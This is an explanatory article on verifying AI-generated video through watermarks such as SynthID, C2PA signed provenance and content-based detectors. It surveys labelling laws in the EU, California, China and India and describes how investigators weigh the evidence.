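Google explains a negative result in two different ways. According to the Gemini help page, it means that Google's AI did not make or edit the file, although a watermark may disappear after many alterations. According to the SynthID Detector's documentation, it does not rule out AI, because the file may come from a generator without SynthID, or heavy editing may have damaged the signal. The second explanation is safer. The detector also cannot recognise watermarks from Seedance or Kling, whose makers are not among the four participating companies.

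Some AI-generated video will always lack a watermark because some generators are open. A company that runs a generator on its own computers can watermark every clip before a user receives it, but someone who downloads a model such as LTX-2.3 controls the whole process and can leave out the watermark or remove it.

A missing watermark may be only weak evidence that a clip is real. Suppose, as an invented example, that a tenth of the clips a newsroom receives are fake. If 57% of the fakes have a readable watermark, a clip without one has a 4.6% chance of being fake. But people who want to deceive a newsroom are likely to choose a generator that doesn't add a watermark. If only 5% of the fakes have a readable one, the chance is 9.5%, close to the 10% before the check.

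### Signing genuine footage in the camera

The opposite approach is to mark real recordings. If cameras sign what they record, a forger has to do without a signature or steal a signing key, and using a generator that doesn't mark its output gives no advantage. The C2PA specification is designed for this use. In one of C2PA's examples, someone films police violence and sends the signed video to a human rights organisation. The organisation can remove the sender's identity from the record, which will then contain a note that information is missing.

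A missing signature is stronger evidence of a fake when more genuine footage is signed. In the same invented newsroom, suppose 2% of genuine clips arrive with a valid signature and no fake does. The chance that an unsigned clip is fake rises only from 10% to 10.2%. If 95% of genuine clips arrived signed, it would rise to 69%. C2PA answers "maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials, noting that they are optional. Many genuine videos will remain unsigned because they are old, were filmed on cheap cameras or lost their records when uploaded. A strict rule against unsigned video would therefore disadvantage people who filmed something important on a device that doesn't sign its footage.

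### Provenance compared with detection from content

Provenance and detection answer different questions, and each works on different files.

| Method | Question it can answer | Files it can be used on |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatch detector | Do the sound and picture fit as they do in real speech? | Any clip with a visible speaker, if fakes fit differently from real clips |
| Single-modality detector | Does one track contain traces like those of known fakes? | Any clip, but with more errors on unseen generators |
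| Person-of-interest detection | Does this person move and speak as in genuine recordings? | Clips of people with enough reference footage |
| SynthID and similar watermarks | Did a participating company's AI make or edit this track? | Generated clips from those companies, if the signal survives |
| Content Credentials | Who signed this file, and what history did they record? | Files that still have their record |

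A content-based detector gives a probability, which becomes less reliable as generators improve. A matching hash and valid signature are near-certain evidence, but only of the file's origin. Results for the same clip can also seem to conflict. For example, a signed camera recording with generated background music could have a SynthID watermark in its sound, while a detector might classify its picture as genuine. All three results would be correct, and the editing history in the signed record would explain the music.

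A clip of an invented doctor, made with an open generator, may have neither a watermark nor a signed record of origin, so only detectors that analyze the clip's content would be of use.

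## Labelling laws and what platforms show viewers

A watermark or signed record helps viewers only if the generator's maker adds it and the platform showing the clip passes the information on. The European Union, California, China and India now require makers to add marks. The rules on what platforms must show vary more, and California's don't take effect until January 2027.

### The European Union

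Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide a generator to mark its output, including sound and video, in a machine-readable way so that others can detect that it is artificial. It also requires organisations that use a generator ("deployers") to tell viewers when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake. The European Commission describes a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, places, events or other things and would falsely appear authentic.

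IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, points out that someone who uses AI for personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. A private person who posts a fake video of a politician therefore has no duty under Article 50 to label it, although the company behind the generator still has to mark it. The definition of a deepfake fits an invented speaker less clearly than an imitation of a real one.

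In July 2026, just before these duties began, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act to give companies four more months to start marking the output of generators already on the market before 2 August. That extension ended on 2 December, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act*, so the marking duty now applies to both old and new generators.

The act doesn't prescribe a technique, but a voluntary code of practice, drafted by independent experts and published by the Commission in June 2026, gives more detail. Companies that sign its section for providers agree to add digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to their output. IPTC notes that the code doesn't name a metadata technology but that only C2PA's standard fits the description. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Commission requires more than one layer of marking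 because it found no single technique that meets the act's standards. The law firm Freshfields lists two exceptions where one layer is enough, free-form text and generators inside closed physical products, but most video generators fit neither.

Signatories also agree to keep existing metadata marks, where feasible, when a user feeds marked material into their systems. For example, if a lip-sync service has signed the code, its altered version of a marked clip should still carry the old marks. Signatories must also ban users from deliberately removing metadata, though a ban is unlikely to deter a forger.

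Each signatory has to give the public a free way to check for its marks, which can be software, an online service or a published specification that others can build on. At present a fact-checker has to try each company's tool in turn. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to fix this, either with a common standard that sends a query to the right detector or with a readable identifier in the file that shows which detector to use. An earlier draft would have made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for sound, images and video, but Freshfields reports that the final version softened this requirement and moved it to the part on interoperability. A publicly readable watermark is easier to check, but it also lets a forger test whether they have removed it.

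Deployers who sign the code agree to use visible or audible labels. According to eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels*, video needs a label at the start and at intervals, and sound needs a spoken disclaimer, repeated in longer recordings.

Signing the code has limited legal effect. The Commission has judged the code adequate and lets signatories rely on it to show that they comply, while other companies have to justify their own methods to national authorities. But under the July amendment, such codes grant no presumption of conformity, so authorities could still find that a signatory's marks don't work well enough.

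The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories for the provider section and 192 for the deployer section, with some organisations in both. Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and the avatar company Synthesia signed the provider section. Lufthansa and Barcelona's provincial council also signed it, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of how much generated video is marked. ByteDance and Kuaishou, the makers of Seedance and Kling, are not on the list. Article 50 still applies to them if they offer their generators in the EU, but they have to show compliance in some other way.

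### California

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50. The Act originally covered only generators with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). An amendment, SB 1000, removed that threshold on 30 September and took effect immediately. According to the text published by the news organisation CalMatters (2026), the Act now covers anyone who produces a generator that the public can use in California.

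Where technically feasible, the maker of a generator must put a hidden disclosure in any image, video or sound that the generator creates or alters. The disclosure must give the company, the generator and its version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether the generator created or altered the content. It must also be extremely hard to remove. Minor changes such as cropping, resizing or removing background noise don't trigger the duty. The list of minor changes doesn't include redrawing a mouth or cloning a voice, so the duty appears to cover lip-sync and voice-cloning programs.

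The act treats a video with sound as one piece of content and doesn't clearly require a mark in each track. If a maker marks only the picture, a forger can lay the generated voice over genuine footage and get a clip with no mark.

The maker must also offer a free checking tool that accepts an uploaded file or a web address and that other programs can use automatically, or direct users to another organisation's tool that reads the maker's marks. SB 1000 changed the act's name for this tool from "AI detection tool" to "disclosure verification tool", which is more accurate because a tool can meet the requirement by reading only the maker's own marks.

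California's SB 1000 removed an earlier duty to offer users a visible label. The legislature argued in the bill that conflicting visible and hidden information damages trust. Viewers in California therefore depend on someone reading the hidden mark, while EU law requires deployers to label deepfakes openly. Before SB 1000 passed, the chairs of the EU working group on marking called the two sets of rules "aligned", according to the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026).

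State and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A maker that left out the disclosure for 30 days would owe $150,000, which is a small sum for the largest companies. Private citizens can't sue under the act.

Open models are harder to regulate. From 1 January 2027, websites that offer generators for download may not knowingly include any that lack the hidden disclosure, according to Morgan Lewis. A maker that knows a licensee has switched the disclosure off must end the licence or send the licensee a formal notice within 72 hours, but it has no duty to look for such cases.

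### China and India

China's labelling measures, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible and hidden labels. A generated video needs a visible notice on its opening frame and near the player, and generated sound needs a spoken notice or a distinctive audio signal. The hidden label, in the file's metadata, identifies the provider. Providers may leave out the visible label at a user's request if the user accepts responsibility for labelling and the provider keeps a record.

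The Chinese measures also require platforms to check the metadata of each upload and label the clip as AI-generated if they find a hidden label. If there is no hidden label but the uploader declares the clip to be generated, the platform labels it as possibly generated. If there is neither a hidden label nor a declaration but the platform finds traces of generation, it labels the clip as suspected of being generated. This last category depends on detection from content, so it has the same problems with false alarms and unseen generators.

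India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let users generate realistic synthetic sound or video must label it prominently, with a spoken notice at the start of a sound recording, and embed permanent metadata or a similar mark where feasible. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether a clip is synthetic, use technical measures to check the answer, and label the clip if it is synthetic.

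| | Who adds the hidden mark | Is sound covered? | Visible or audible label | Checking tool from the maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Provider of the generator | Yes | Required from deployers for deepfakes | Free tool or specification, under the code |
| California | Maker of the generator | Yes | Not required | Free tool, under the act |
| China | Provider of the generator | Yes | Required from providers and platforms | Not required |
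| India | Service that offers the generator | Yes | Required from services and large platforms | Not required |

### What reaches the viewer

In October 2025 the Washington Post tested whether marks survive an upload. Its journalists made a fake video with Sora, which includes Content Credentials in its files, and posted it on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and they had to open the description to see this.

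One video can't show how often a particular platform labels marked uploads, because a platform that labelled half of them would have had an even chance of missing this one. The result is stronger evidence about the eight platforms together. If each had labelled half of all marked uploads, independently of the others, the chance that no more than one would label this video is 9/256, or about 3.5%. Labelling was therefore probably rare at the time, although the test took place before the EU and Californian duties began.

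Meta announced its approach to labelling AI-generated content in February 2024, 20 months before Facebook and Instagram failed the Post's test. *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Reinisch, July 2026) describes a newer research demo that helps people check whether Meta AI made an image. Meta has also warned that a growing number of different labels could end up "overwhelming people", according to PPC Land.

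California law will soon cover much of what the Post found. The state first gave platforms duties over provenance data in 2025, with AB 853 (CalMatters, 2025), and revised them in September 2026 with AB 2713 (CalMatters, 2026). The revised law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to social media, file-sharing and mass messaging services and to search engines with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must detect provenance data in the content they distribute and show clearly whether it identifies a clip as AI-generated or as a camera recording. They must also let users inspect the data, and may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible.

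A notice may not be clear and conspicuous enough for the new rule if viewers have to open the description to find it. The rule will still leave other gaps. Platforms only have to deal with data that follows, or works with, widely adopted specifications from a standards body, so they might have no duty to look for a company's private watermark in a clip that has lost its Content Credentials. A platform might also argue that it can't feasibly keep a signed record when it re-encodes a video. The rule does nothing about unmarked fakes, or fakes that a fraudster shows to a single employee in a live video call.

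Article 50 places duties on providers and deployers, so it has no equivalent rule for platforms. Gazis and colleagues point to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to manage systemic risks, but that obligation is much more general.

Watermark detectors are slowly becoming less tied to one company. In July 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) listed Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI as partners for Google's SynthID watermark. When Google opened its detector to the public in October, Rijo's list of the companies it covered did not include Apple or ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices. Covering voice companies matters as much as covering video generators, because a cloned voice can turn genuine footage into a fake without any generated pictures.

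### Whether marks can replace detection

The case for relying on marks is that, unlike detectors, they don't become less reliable as generators improve. A valid signature is also much easier to explain than a detector's score. If nearly all cameras and generators marked their output, a platform could sort most clips without judging their content.

Forgers can avoid generators that add marks, so the most harmful fakes may be the least likely to be marked. It is hard to measure how many unmarked fakes there are, because those that nobody detects aren't counted. But the best generators are commercial services, and many forgers won't go to much trouble to avoid marks.

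Gazis and colleagues favour what they call defence in depth, which combines content-based detection, provenance, and rules that hold platforms and companies accountable. They don't expect detection to be enough by itself, because generators keep changing, platforms alter the files, and faking a video costs less than checking it thoroughly. They also object to treating deepfake detection as a single classification problem. An impersonated executive, an invented event and genuine footage with misleading narration need different checks. Neither looking for a watermark nor comparing lips with speech would catch the misleading narration if the narrator were human and off screen.

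Human rights groups worry that marks could expose the people who use them. WITNESS (2026), an organisation that helps people document abuses on video, objected that the second draft of the EU code acknowledged privacy concerns for watermarks and fingerprinting but not for signed metadata, the method that most companies would use. It didn't think EU data protection law was enough to close that gap. It also asked for stronger rules on open-weight models, public reporting and keeping the chain of provenance intact.

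The final code, as IPTC quotes it, encourages companies to add richer metadata without privacy-sensitive information. Where personal details are strictly necessary or the user asks for them, it recommends storing them separately from the AI mark. California similarly bars its checking tools from displaying personal information without that person's consent. But the unique identifier that the state requires could still point to a user if the company kept a record of who made each clip. This risk would matter most to someone who used AI to blur a witness's face or disguise a voice.

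Gazis and colleagues describe how people come to dismiss authentic recordings as AI, and how public figures can exploit that doubt to escape accountability, an effect known as the liar's dividend. Marks could reduce this effect by helping honest witnesses prove where a video came from, but could worsen it if viewers learned to suspect every unmarked clip. Morgan Lewis reports that camera and phone makers in California won't have to support signed recording until 2028, and people will use older devices for years after that.

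### How investigators work on real cases

Hany Farid, who helped to develop the closed-lip check and the comparison of two transcripts, estimates that half of the content widely viewed online is fake, according to CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026). This is one expert's estimate, and it isn't limited to video. If half of the clips that reach an investigator were fake, a detector that caught 90% of fakes and wrongly flagged 1% of real clips would be right in about 99% of the cases it flagged, compared with 8.3% if one clip in a thousand were fake. But about 9% of the clips it passed as real would be fake, so a pass would be less reliable than a flag.

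The same CBS report describes a case in which a video's authenticity mattered. In February 2026 a Tomahawk missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. President Trump suggested that the missile might have been somebody else's, and Iran released a video as evidence that it was American. Someone could easily have dismissed the video by calling it fake. A check for generation or editing could establish whether the video was a genuine recording, but not who fired the missile, particularly as Trump argued that other countries also buy Tomahawks. Identifying who fired it takes other evidence, such as where and when the video was filmed and records of who was operating in the area.

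Investigators rarely rely on a single test, and a second test adds more evidence if it is independent of the first. Suppose that one clip in ten is fake, and that a suspicious lip-sync result is five times as common among fakes as among real clips. A suspicious result then raises the probability of a fake from 10% to 36%. If an equally strong, independent check of the sound also gives a suspicious result, the probability rises to 74%. But if the same heavy compression caused both results, the probability stays at 36%. Investigators therefore have good reason to look for the least processed copy of a file before testing it, and to prefer checks that fail for different reasons.

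WITNESS runs a Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which connects fact-checkers and journalists with forensic specialists when a recording is disputed. In 2023 Palanivel Thiagarajan, a minister in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, dismissed two leaked recordings of his voice as fakes. The news site Rest of World had them examined with the force's help. The specialists judged the second recording genuine but could not determine whether the first was. Both recordings were audio only, so a detector that looks for mismatches between sound and picture could not have been used.
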